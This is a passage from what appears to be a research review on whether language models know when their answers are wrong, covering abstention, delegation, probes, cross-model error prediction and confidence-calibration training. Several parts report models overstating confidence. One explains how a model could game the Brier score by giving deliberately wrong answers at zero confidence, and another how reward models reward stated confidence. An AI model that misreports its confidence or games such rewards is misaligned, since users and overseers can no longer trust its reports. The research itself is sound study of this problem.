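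The researchers also tested whether Gemma's hidden states at the last token before the answer contained better information about correctness. A probe trained on those states to predict correctness reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated token probability. Any information the probe found beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict which questions Gemma would decline (AUROC 0.51). Gemma therefore acted on a confidence signal, but in this setting it had little hidden knowledge of correctness to communicate.

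That conclusion applies to one model, one kind of question and one position in the text. The earlier experiments on Gemma suggest that it stores an evaluation after its answer, which a probe before the answer would miss. GPT-4o may also be different. Its token probability had an AUROC of 0.746 and its stated confidence 0.546, which fits the communication explanation well, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its hidden states.

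The same hidden states also predicted the part of Gemma's choices to decline that the two confidence measures could not explain, with an AUROC of 0.77. Question difficulty and content did not explain this part either, and Kumaran and colleagues leave its nature open. Much of what makes Gemma decline is evidently something other than confidence as they measured it.

### Handing a question to someone else

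A model can act on doubt by delegating a question as well as by declining to answer it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can opt out of a hard trial. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has done on similar questions. It then answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. He tested 17 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on science questions and obscure facts.

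Many of the models handed questions to their teammate more often when they had got them wrong in an earlier test. After controlling for visible features such as topic and length, the correlation between earlier correctness and the choice to answer was never above 0.3. The choice correlated more strongly with how widely the model had spread its probability over the options, at nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above both its own accuracy and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

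As with probes, these choices may reflect how hard a question looks rather than the model's estimate of its own reliability. Ackerman asked the models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. This estimate, together with the question's visible features, often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's earlier uncertainty or correctness. Some cues misled the models. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

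The controls in the abstention study only partly address this worry because they summarized each question's meaning in ten numbers, which kept only 23 percent of the variation in the original representation. Cues in the remaining 77 percent could still influence both confidence and the choice to decline.

Delegation also depends on habits unrelated to confidence. Some models, especially OpenAI's, rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Training that rewards guessing, discussed later, could produce such a habit. A model with this habit may estimate its own reliability well even if its behavior doesn't show it.

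### When help costs too much

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, separated confidence from the decision that should follow from it. Seven open models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-E4B, could answer a question themselves or consult an expert whose accuracy the prompt stated. A right answer earned one point and consulting had a price. A model trying to maximize its score should consult only when

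a − k > C

where a is the expert's accuracy, k is the price and C is the model's own chance of being right. With an expert who is right 80 percent of the time and a price of 0.1 points, it should ask for help whenever its own chance is below 70 percent.

All seven models asked for help more often when their confidence was low, which again shows that they use a confidence signal to some extent. When there was no penalty for waiting, they asked for help on 38 to 98 percent of the questions in their least confident tenth and 0 to 52 percent in their most confident tenth.

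The models hardly responded to anything else in the formula. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points when asking carried no penalty, but it changed them by between −4 and +6. At the highest penalty, a right answer from the expert scored at most −0.5 and a wrong answer from the model scored 0, yet the models still asked for help in 21 to 94 percent of cases. In a wider test of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 16 asked more than half the time at this penalty.

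A model's poor choice of action is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, because much of the failure is in working out how to act on the confidence. On purely numerical versions of the problem, where the prompt gave the accuracies and costs, the seven models chose the better action only 59 to 69 percent of the time. When the prompt gave both expected scores, this rose to 83 to 100 percent.

In a further experiment, a fixed rule chose between the model's answer and the expert's by comparing the model's recalibrated stated confidence with the expert's accuracy and the price. Across eight models, this gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. But a rule that used only each model's overall accuracy, and therefore treated every question alike, gained just as much, so the stated confidence in individual answers added nothing useful to the decision.

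### Wagers as a measure of confidence

Betting is another way to measure a model's confidence without asking for a percentage. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the three predicting models also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction, and won or lost that amount.

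| Stake | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions backed by the largest bets were almost always right, but those bets made up only 3 percent of the total. Across all four sizes, bet size separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.62, no better than many of the stated confidences reported so far. The comparison condition had no confidence ratings, so the experiment can't show that a bet reveals more than a stated percentage would.

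Even optimal wagers would be hard to convert into probabilities. At even odds, each unit staked has an expected gain of 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right. A player who cares only about the expected total should stake as much as possible on the bets it is most likely to win, so its stakes would show how it ranks the bets by confidence but not how confident it is in each.

These bets were also about other models. The players had a description of each of the six. The weakest, Gemma 2 2B, got 22 percent of the questions right, and the strongest, DeepSeek R1, got 97 percent. Knowing which models were weak would be enough to place many of the bets well, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model knows when its own answers are wrong.

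### Estimates that do not fall after failure

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four families of chatbots to estimate their scores before and after answering trivia questions, predicting football games and Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Bittel reports for the university in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both groups were overconfident beforehand, but only the people corrected their estimates afterwards.

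In the clearest example, Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93 on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did. The researchers collected the data over two years from changing versions of ChatGPT, Bard (later Gemini), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, so the results describe these product lines over that period rather than a single current model.

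In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found a similar pattern in debates between models. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QwQ-32B, held 60 three-round debates. After each of its speeches, a model gave a private "bet" from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the bets should average about 50. They averaged 72.9 after the first round and 83.3 after the last. In 61.7 percent of debates, both sides ended with a bet of at least 75.

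The average bet also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1 to 75.2, so the rise did not depend on one model believing it was better than the other. When the prompt also said that the chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, the average bet started at 50.0 and rose to 57.1. Each model had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's, in the first round as in the last, so that difference doesn't explain the increase. A bias toward text the model wrote itself, like the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for answers, would fit the pattern better.

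Neither experiment tested whether models act on their uncertainty. Gemini's 14.40 is a stated estimate, and the debaters' bets had no consequences, so both are further examples of unreliable reports. Gemini's result does make the communication explanation harder to defend, because its estimate rose after the task. If Gemini had an accurate internal estimate and only reported it on an inflated scale, the number should have fallen, even if it stayed too high. But both experiments used totals or averages, which can't show whether confidence was higher for the right sketches than the wrong ones, or for the winning side than the losing one.

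Missing feedback may also account for part of the failure to update. A model that misreads a sketch still produces a plausible guess, and the conversation contains no sign of the error unless someone marks the guess wrong. In the betting experiment, the players learned the results after each round, and their predictions improved from 75 percent correct in the first round to 87 percent in the fourth. Todasco measured how well the players judged other models, but the same procedure would work for a model's own answers. If Gemini's estimate fell after it saw which sketches it had got wrong, the original error would have come from a lack of information about its performance. If the estimate stayed near 14, the error would have come from how the model turns that information into a number.

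## Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does

Researchers test whether a model's internal signal reflects more than question difficulty by having a second model predict the first model's errors from the same questions. If the second model predicts them as well as the internal signal does, question difficulty is enough to explain the signal's accuracy.

The comparison depends on which outside model is used. A weak one may miss signs of difficulty that any capable model would detect, and a strong one that is given the first model's answer may catch errors simply because it can solve the problem itself.

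### Cues in the question

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) used a very weak outside model, a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its topic and form. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, making it several hundred times smaller than LLaMA-3-8B, the model whose errors it had to predict. It stores few facts and has no access to LLaMA, so a predictor trained on its output can use little except cues in the question.

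Cues in the questions were enough to predict a model's errors with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of factual questions. One cue is the topic, since a model may be better at science than at history. Another is the type of question, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. Faulty marking also creates cues. If the answer key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" gets no credit, and the predictor learns that answers to such questions tend to be marked wrong.

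Seo and colleagues then removed some of these cues by testing on topics absent from the training questions. For Mintaka, they also removed the yes-or-no questions. The table compares the encoder with a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states. Both work from the question, before LLaMA answers.

| Questions | AUROC, sentence encoder | AUROC, probe on LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 |
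| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes-or-no questions | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 |

LLaMA predicted its own errors on ParaRel with an AUROC of 0.888, but this is not strong evidence of self-knowledge, because the encoder came close to that score without any information about LLaMA. Both predictors did much worse on new topics.

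Seo and colleagues treat the remaining difference, 0.06 to 0.15 in this table, as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The difference probably overstates that awareness, because the encoder may not capture that the person in a question is obscure. Another large language model would capture this, so the information is not specific to LLaMA.

They also found that a simple score can do better than the probe on new topics. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and computed the score from the probabilities of its top candidates for the first token. On new ParaRel topics, the score had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.595 without the instruction, which fits Kim and Kang's results on short answers.

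### Two large models predicting each other

Xiao and colleagues trained two equally capable models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU questions, using about 10,000 graded answers for each pairing. The predictor saw only the question in one version and both the question and the full response in the other.

Given only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. Llama answers about 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would score about the same. AUROC is therefore a more useful comparison.

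| Model whose errors are predicted | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models. To separate this general ability from self-knowledge, we can compare the average score for self-prediction with the average for cross-prediction. With only the question as input, self-prediction scores about 0.013 higher. The same calculation gives differences of 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models in the paper. All three differences are positive, so models may be slightly better at predicting themselves, but each test used only about 3,500 questions, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

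When the predictor also received the response, self-prediction was worse than cross-prediction by 0.017 for the large pair and 0.014 for a smaller pair. This makes sense because another model with different knowledge is more likely to detect a mistake that the first model treats as plausible.

Training might have hidden some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of each model's errors, including its own. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 for the other four models and 0.79 for itself.

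*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports a similar advantage for outside models without asking any model for a judgment. The study predicted Qwen2.5-7B's errors on 500 MMLU questions from whether two larger models of other families agreed with Qwen's answers. This method had an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.653 for agreement among 100 of Qwen's own samples. Agreement with two outside models also predicted errors better for three of the four other models tested, but not for Phi-3-mini (0.801 against 0.809).

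### A predictor trained on eight models' records

If another model can mostly predict whether a model's answers are correct, it might learn to do so better from many models' mistakes than from one model's. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each answer marked correct or incorrect. They compared this general predictor with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's answers.

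The general predictor had a higher AUROC for all eight models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825 on MMLU. It predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.867 against 0.835). For Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

The result shows that much of what predicts one model's errors also predicts another's. But the general predictor learned from eight times as many marked answers as each of the others, so the result doesn't show that other models' marked answers are more useful than an equal number of the model's own.

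Question difficulty explains only part of this. In one breakdown, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.781 when given only the question, 0.852 when also given the chosen option, and 0.890 when given the full response. The option let it compare the answer with its own knowledge, and the full response added the wording and, for some questions, the working. The name of the answering model added little, since removing it lowered the AUROC with the chosen option only from 0.852 to 0.847.

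### How agreement hides a private signal

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that these comparisons can miss real self-knowledge because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. The three models they mainly studied, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. One model's signal about whether it will answer correctly will therefore also predict another model's results fairly well.

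Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 40 and both are wrong on 40. Only A is right on another 10, and only B is right on the last 10. We want to predict A's errors, and we have two signals:

- A's hidden states contain a signal about A that is correct for 80 percent of the questions in each of these four groups.
- B's hidden states contain a perfect signal about B and no information about A.

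| Questions used for the test | AUROC, A's signal | AUROC, B's signal |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The 20 where only one model is right | 0.80 | 0 |

On the 20 questions where the models disagree, A's own signal predicts its errors clearly better than B's does, because B's signal always points the wrong way. Across all 100 questions, the two signals predict A's errors equally well. B's signal is high on 40 of the 50 questions that A gets right and 10 of the 50 that it gets wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. A researcher who looked only at the overall result would miss the difference and conclude that A has no private information.

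Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the training questions but tested them on the questions where the two models disagreed. They did not retrain the probes on that subset, because A is right on those questions exactly when B is wrong. In the example, a retrained probe could reverse B's signal to predict A's errors perfectly, and so do better than A's own signal without any access to A.

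### A small advantage on facts

The probes read the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model answered. On the full test sets, most models' own probes did no better than the best outside probe. Gemma's did slightly better on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so its advantage may only mean that they represent questions well.

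Among questions where the models disagreed, each model's own probe predicted its errors better than another model's probe did for all three factual sets, but not for mathematics. This is probably because whether a model can recall a fact depends partly on its training text, while the steps that make a mathematics problem hard are visible to any model that reads it. The advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and grew toward the later ones, as we would expect if it came from the model's attempt to recall the answer.

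Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5 percent. This is not a difference in accuracy but a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC)

With the larger Qwen3-32B added as another outside source, the advantage for the three main models was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, or 3 to 7 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Seven of the nine differences were statistically significant. For Gemma on trivia, an advantage of 0.034 closed 6.8 percent of the gap, so the outside probe must have had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation for all nine comparisons gives 0.50 to 0.57 for the models' own probes. Even probes with access to the right model's hidden states therefore predicted which of these questions it would answer correctly barely better than chance. These figures are averages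 over layers; at the best layer, the advantage was 0.030 to 0.081.

The test also exaggerates how useful private information is to a user. As the example shows, B's signal is misleading when the models disagree, so some of the advantage may come from B's signal pushing the outside probe toward wrong predictions. That still suggests that at least one of the models has information specific to itself, but it doesn't suggest that A's own signal is good.

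Much of what the probes detect seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by replacing each question with a list of its names and nouns, introduced by "This text discusses". On the three factual datasets, probes on these lists kept 54 to 75 percent of the original probes' advantage over guessing.

The probes may also have missed private information that appears later, such as the evaluation that Gemma 3 27B stores just after its answer. Repeating the disagreement test just after the answer would check this.

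### Errors that look like recall

A model may also have no useful signal for some errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide factual errors into two kinds. In an unassociated error, the model relies little on the subject of the question. For example, it may guess a plausible city, such as Portland, when asked where an obscure person was born. In an associated error, the model gives a wrong answer because its training text often mentions that answer with the subject, as when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The researchers suspected that a model produces associated errors in much the same way as correct answers.

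They tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

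The table shows how well several signals separated LLaMA's correct answers from each kind of error.

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which require no access to LLaMA, identified unassociated errors about as well as token probability did. For associated errors, page views and token probability were no better than guessing, and the probe was only moderately useful. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true. They did not test stated confidence.

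Some of this similarity follows from how they defined associated errors, as those that depend on the name about as much as correct answers do. The definition doesn't explain all of it, because the hidden states for these errors also resembled those for correct answers in other ways, such as their position in later layers.

Associated errors made up only 16 percent of LLaMA's errors in this test, so a probe can miss them and still do well overall. They were more common for well-known people. Among the most popular subjects, 14 percent of all answers were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were the kind that is hard to detect.

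Training the model to decline had the same limit. Cheang and colleagues trained one version of LLaMA to decline when it would make an unassociated error, and it did so in 82 percent of new cases. A version trained on associated errors declined in only 33 percent of the cases where it would make one.

### Why a new format cannot supply missing doubt

Let h be the model's hidden states when it starts to state its confidence. A format, whether percentages, categories or hedges, sets how the model turns these states into a report:

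r = g(h)

If h has the same distribution for right and wrong answers, then so does r, whatever g is, and the report's AUROC is 0.5. Using a new scale, steering the last stage of the computation, or recalibrating the result changes g, so none of these can raise the AUROC. If the distributions overlap only partly, as the probe's 0.69 suggests for associated errors, a better format could recover at most the separation that exists in h.

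Prompts that make the model do more work are different because they change h. For example, a model that has just answered "Chicago" might recall Hawaii if asked to list what it knows about Obama's childhood.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether their own answers were correct. The important cases were right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A signal for truth should be higher for the rejected right answers than for the endorsed wrong ones.

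Lu took hidden states from the end of the answer, before the model was asked whether the answer was correct. Lu fitted a direction in these states to correctness alone, using questions about either mathematics or films, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, scores along this direction tended to be higher for the wrong answers that the model endorsed. The signal that carried over between subjects was therefore closer to the model's opinion of its answer than to the truth. In these cases, the hidden states and the model's verdict were both wrong, so reading the states directly would not have revealed a doubt that the model failed to report.

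These cases were selected, though. A model's judgment is usually correct, so a probe that tracks that judgment will still predict errors fairly well.

### Usable and privileged information

An internal signal is usable if the model could draw on it to state a more informative confidence, and privileged if another model given the same question could not recover it. The communication explanation requires a usable signal, but the signal does not have to be privileged.

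Suppose the model in the earlier example, which always states 95 percent, has hidden states that separate the questions about capitals from those about small towns, and that it could use this information. Stating 95 percent for both groups is then a communication failure, even though an outsider could have told them apart just as well.

The results from Xiao and colleagues therefore don't refute the communication explanation. GLM-4.5-Air is still evidence for it, because its probe did better than its stated confidence. Even if another model could match that probe, the stated confidence left out information that the probe used.

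These results refute a stronger version of the poor-communication explanation, in which models obtain an accurate private estimate of their own reliability through introspection but misreport it. In most tests, other models predicted a model's errors about as well as the model itself did, and the private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions was weak.

Whether a model can use information about its errors to assess itself also needs separate evidence. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophy paper, points out that a model can contain such information, and sometimes even use it, without that information being available when it assesses itself.

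When given information about their reliability, models seem to treat it much as an outsider would. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) gave 26 models that process images a record of past answers and asked them to predict their own accuracy. When shown another model's record presented as their own, all 26 shifted their predictions toward it, by an average of 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the records. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used their own measured history to predict how they would behave. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same history, predicted their behavior better, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

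*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answers to related questions. In all five model families, the model's own explanations helped more than a different model's explanations of the same answer. The advantage was small, at 0.9 to 4.6 percentage points on the datasets for which the paper gives figures.

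Those explanations concern what a model will do, not whether it will be right. A model could have privileged information about its behavior without having any about its correctness, because its behavior depends on its own computation, while its correctness also depends on the world. An explanation that mentions Obama's career in Chicago might help someone predict the model's next answer about him, but the model could not learn from it that he was born in Honolulu.

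## Training models to report confidence

Training usually makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated, at least on questions like those in the training set. This improvement doesn't show why the model was miscalibrated before. Training may have connected the stated number to an internal signal the model already had, as the communication explanation predicts. Or it may have taught the model something new about which questions it gets wrong, in which case the model had little self-knowledge to report before training.

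How much training a model needs and how widely its calibration improves can help distinguish poor communication from poor self-knowledge. A model that already has an internal signal of whether its answers are right, and only has to learn to report it, should need little data and should improve on new subjects too. A model that has to learn how often it is right should need many answers graded right or wrong, and should improve mainly on the subjects they cover. Lin and colleagues reasoned this way about GPT-3 in 2022.

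This test is not strict, because a model could learn from a few examples to be less sure about obscure people. This habit would help in many subjects but would not be specific to the model. As with changes of format, AUROC is better evidence than ECE.

### How ordinary training distorts confidence

Part of the problem comes from how developers grade answers. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, give this as one reason for models' overconfidence, citing *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025).

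Training on human preferences adds another bias. In RLHF, a reward model scores each reply, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues tested reward models by attaching a high or a low confidence score to the same reply. Every reward model tended to rate the reply higher when it came with high confidence, some more strongly than others. A language model can therefore get a higher reward by stating higher confidence, whatever its answer.

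Leng and colleagues also proposed two corrections to this reward. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) later used trivia questions to test models trained with these corrections. The models' ECEs were 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the 0.35 of an ordinary Llama 3 8B.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions to measure the combined effect of this later training. Average stated confidence was higher after tuning in all nine comparisons, although accuracy often barely changed. The ECE of token probability was also higher in all nine, but the ECE of stated confidence was lower in six. The table shows the results for Llama, in percent.

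| Questions | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Base | 82.2 | 49.2 | 33.0 | 8.0 |
| ARC-Easy | Tuned | 82.2 | 90.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| MMLU | Base | 64.1 | 48.2 | 16.6 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Tuned | 68.4 | 91.8 | 23.7 | 5.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 70.8 | 46.8 | 24.0 | 7.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Tuned | 75.9 | 91.1 | 15.9 | 11.5 |

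Llama's average stated confidence was about 48 percent on every question set before tuning and about 91 percent afterwards, although accuracy varied by 14 to 18 percentage points across the sets. Tuning seems to have replaced a default that was too low with one that was too high. On the easiest questions, 91 percent happened to be close to Llama's accuracy, so ECE fell there without any sign that Llama had become better at identifying its errors.

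The higher ECE of token probability suggests that post-training distorts the scale of internal signals as well as reported confidence, as Zhang and colleagues also found. Proskurina and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning also removed information about which answers were wrong.

### A reward for stating the right number

If ordinary rewards encourage overconfidence, a different reward could encourage accurate confidence. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports a confidence of q. The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

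L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives

L(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero when q equals p, so the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true chance. If p is 0.6, a report of 95 percent has an expected loss of 0.36, while a report of 60 percent has one of 0.24. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

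Used alone, the Brier loss has a loophole. A model that always reports q = p still loses p(1 − p) on average, and this is zero when p is zero. It could therefore get a perfect score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

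Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The best report is still q = p, which makes the expected reward p², so it rises with the chance of being right. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30 percent chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer earns nothing.

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. For a reported confidence q, the penalty is −log q if the answer is right and −log(1 − q) if it is wrong. It doesn't work in the same formula because its penalties have no upper limit. With natural logarithms, a model that honestly reports 60 percent confidence receives an average penalty of 0.67, which is more than its average reward of 0.60 for being right. The model would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues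 use the logarithmic score but avoid this problem by generating the answer first, holding it fixed and training only the confidence that follows.

Neither reward gives the model information directly. If a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it does best by stating its average accuracy every time. In the earlier example, the model that always states 95 percent would learn to state 60. To improve further, a model must use a signal it already has or learn one from the marked answers.

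### What the calibration reward achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They compared this method with ordinary training that rewards only right answers, then tested the resulting models on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

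| Training and confidence signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

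After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones, although its token probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. This gap fits the poor-communication explanation. Training with the calibration reward closed most of the gap, and accuracy was only slightly lower (62.1 percent, against 63.0 with ordinary training).

The improvement also carried over to other subjects, where the trained model's stated confidence had a higher AUROC than both token probability and the separate classifier. But its ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 elsewhere. The way it had learned to rank its answers still worked on new subjects, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. It also still gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

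The amount of training data and the breadth of transfer support different explanations of this result. Wide transfer suggests an existing signal, but 20,000 marked questions are enough to teach a model a good deal. The researchers also removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA prompts. A model could raise its AUROC on HotpotQA just by detecting missing evidence, though this would not help with mathematics problems that come without any paragraphs.

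The written analysis raises the same problem as step-by-step prompts, because it may produce a new estimate. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other sets. Adding the analysis to the model with ordinary training lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Damani and colleagues don't report AUROC for these versions.

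Training on mathematics transferred less well. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects, while a separate classifier reached 0.78 on mathematics. First training the model on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on other subjects. This small number of examples closed the gap with the classifier, which suggests that the model already had much of the information. But accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by also using the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

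Bani-Harouni and colleagues started with a model that showed a clearer failure of communication. On trivia questions, Llama 3 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.586, while agreement among its repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.821. They report that training the model on trivia with the logarithmic reward made it much better calibrated, and that the improvement carried over to questions about common sense and medicine. They suggest that the model developed a general awareness of its confidence, but better calibration on new subjects is weak evidence for that by itself.

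### Fine-tuning on sampling agreement

A more direct way to test for an open channel is to train a model to state a signal that researchers can already measure. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. (Steyvers also led the earlier study of how readers judge a model's answers.) They built the training examples as follows:

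1. Ask the model each question ten times, and record its most common answer and the share of samples that gave it.
2. Group the questions by this share and calculate the accuracy of each group. For example, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35 percent.
3. Train the model to give its most common answer, with the group's accuracy as its confidence. A little random noise keeps the model from memorizing a few fixed values.

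Two questions with the same sampling agreement get almost the same target, even if the model was right on one and wrong on the other. The marked answers set the scale, but the model doesn't learn from them which individual answers were wrong. If AUROC rises, the model has most likely learned to report its own sampling agreement or something close to it.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on 2,000 examples raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K mathematics problems. On trivia, 800 examples raised it from 0.75 to 0.83. ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.75 to 0.04, but the starting figure is misleadingly high because the researchers had dropped many questions on which all ten samples agreed. The remaining questions were harder, which made the untrained model look more overconfident. Accuracy was about the same before and after training, so better answers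 don't explain the higher AUROC.

To report sampling agreement in a single run, the trained model must have learned something that predicts how its other answers would turn out. Kirchhof and colleagues had found that models couldn't describe their range of answers without seeing samples, even after fine-tuning. But a single number is much easier to report, and it may require only a rough estimate of how much the model's answers would vary.

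### Transfer between subjects and between tasks

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models on a second task, in which the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The training target was the question on which the model's sampled answers agreed more. If both tasks relied on the same confidence estimate, and training improved that estimate, training on either task should improve performance on both.

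The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini stated its confidence in single answers on three subjects absent from its training. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

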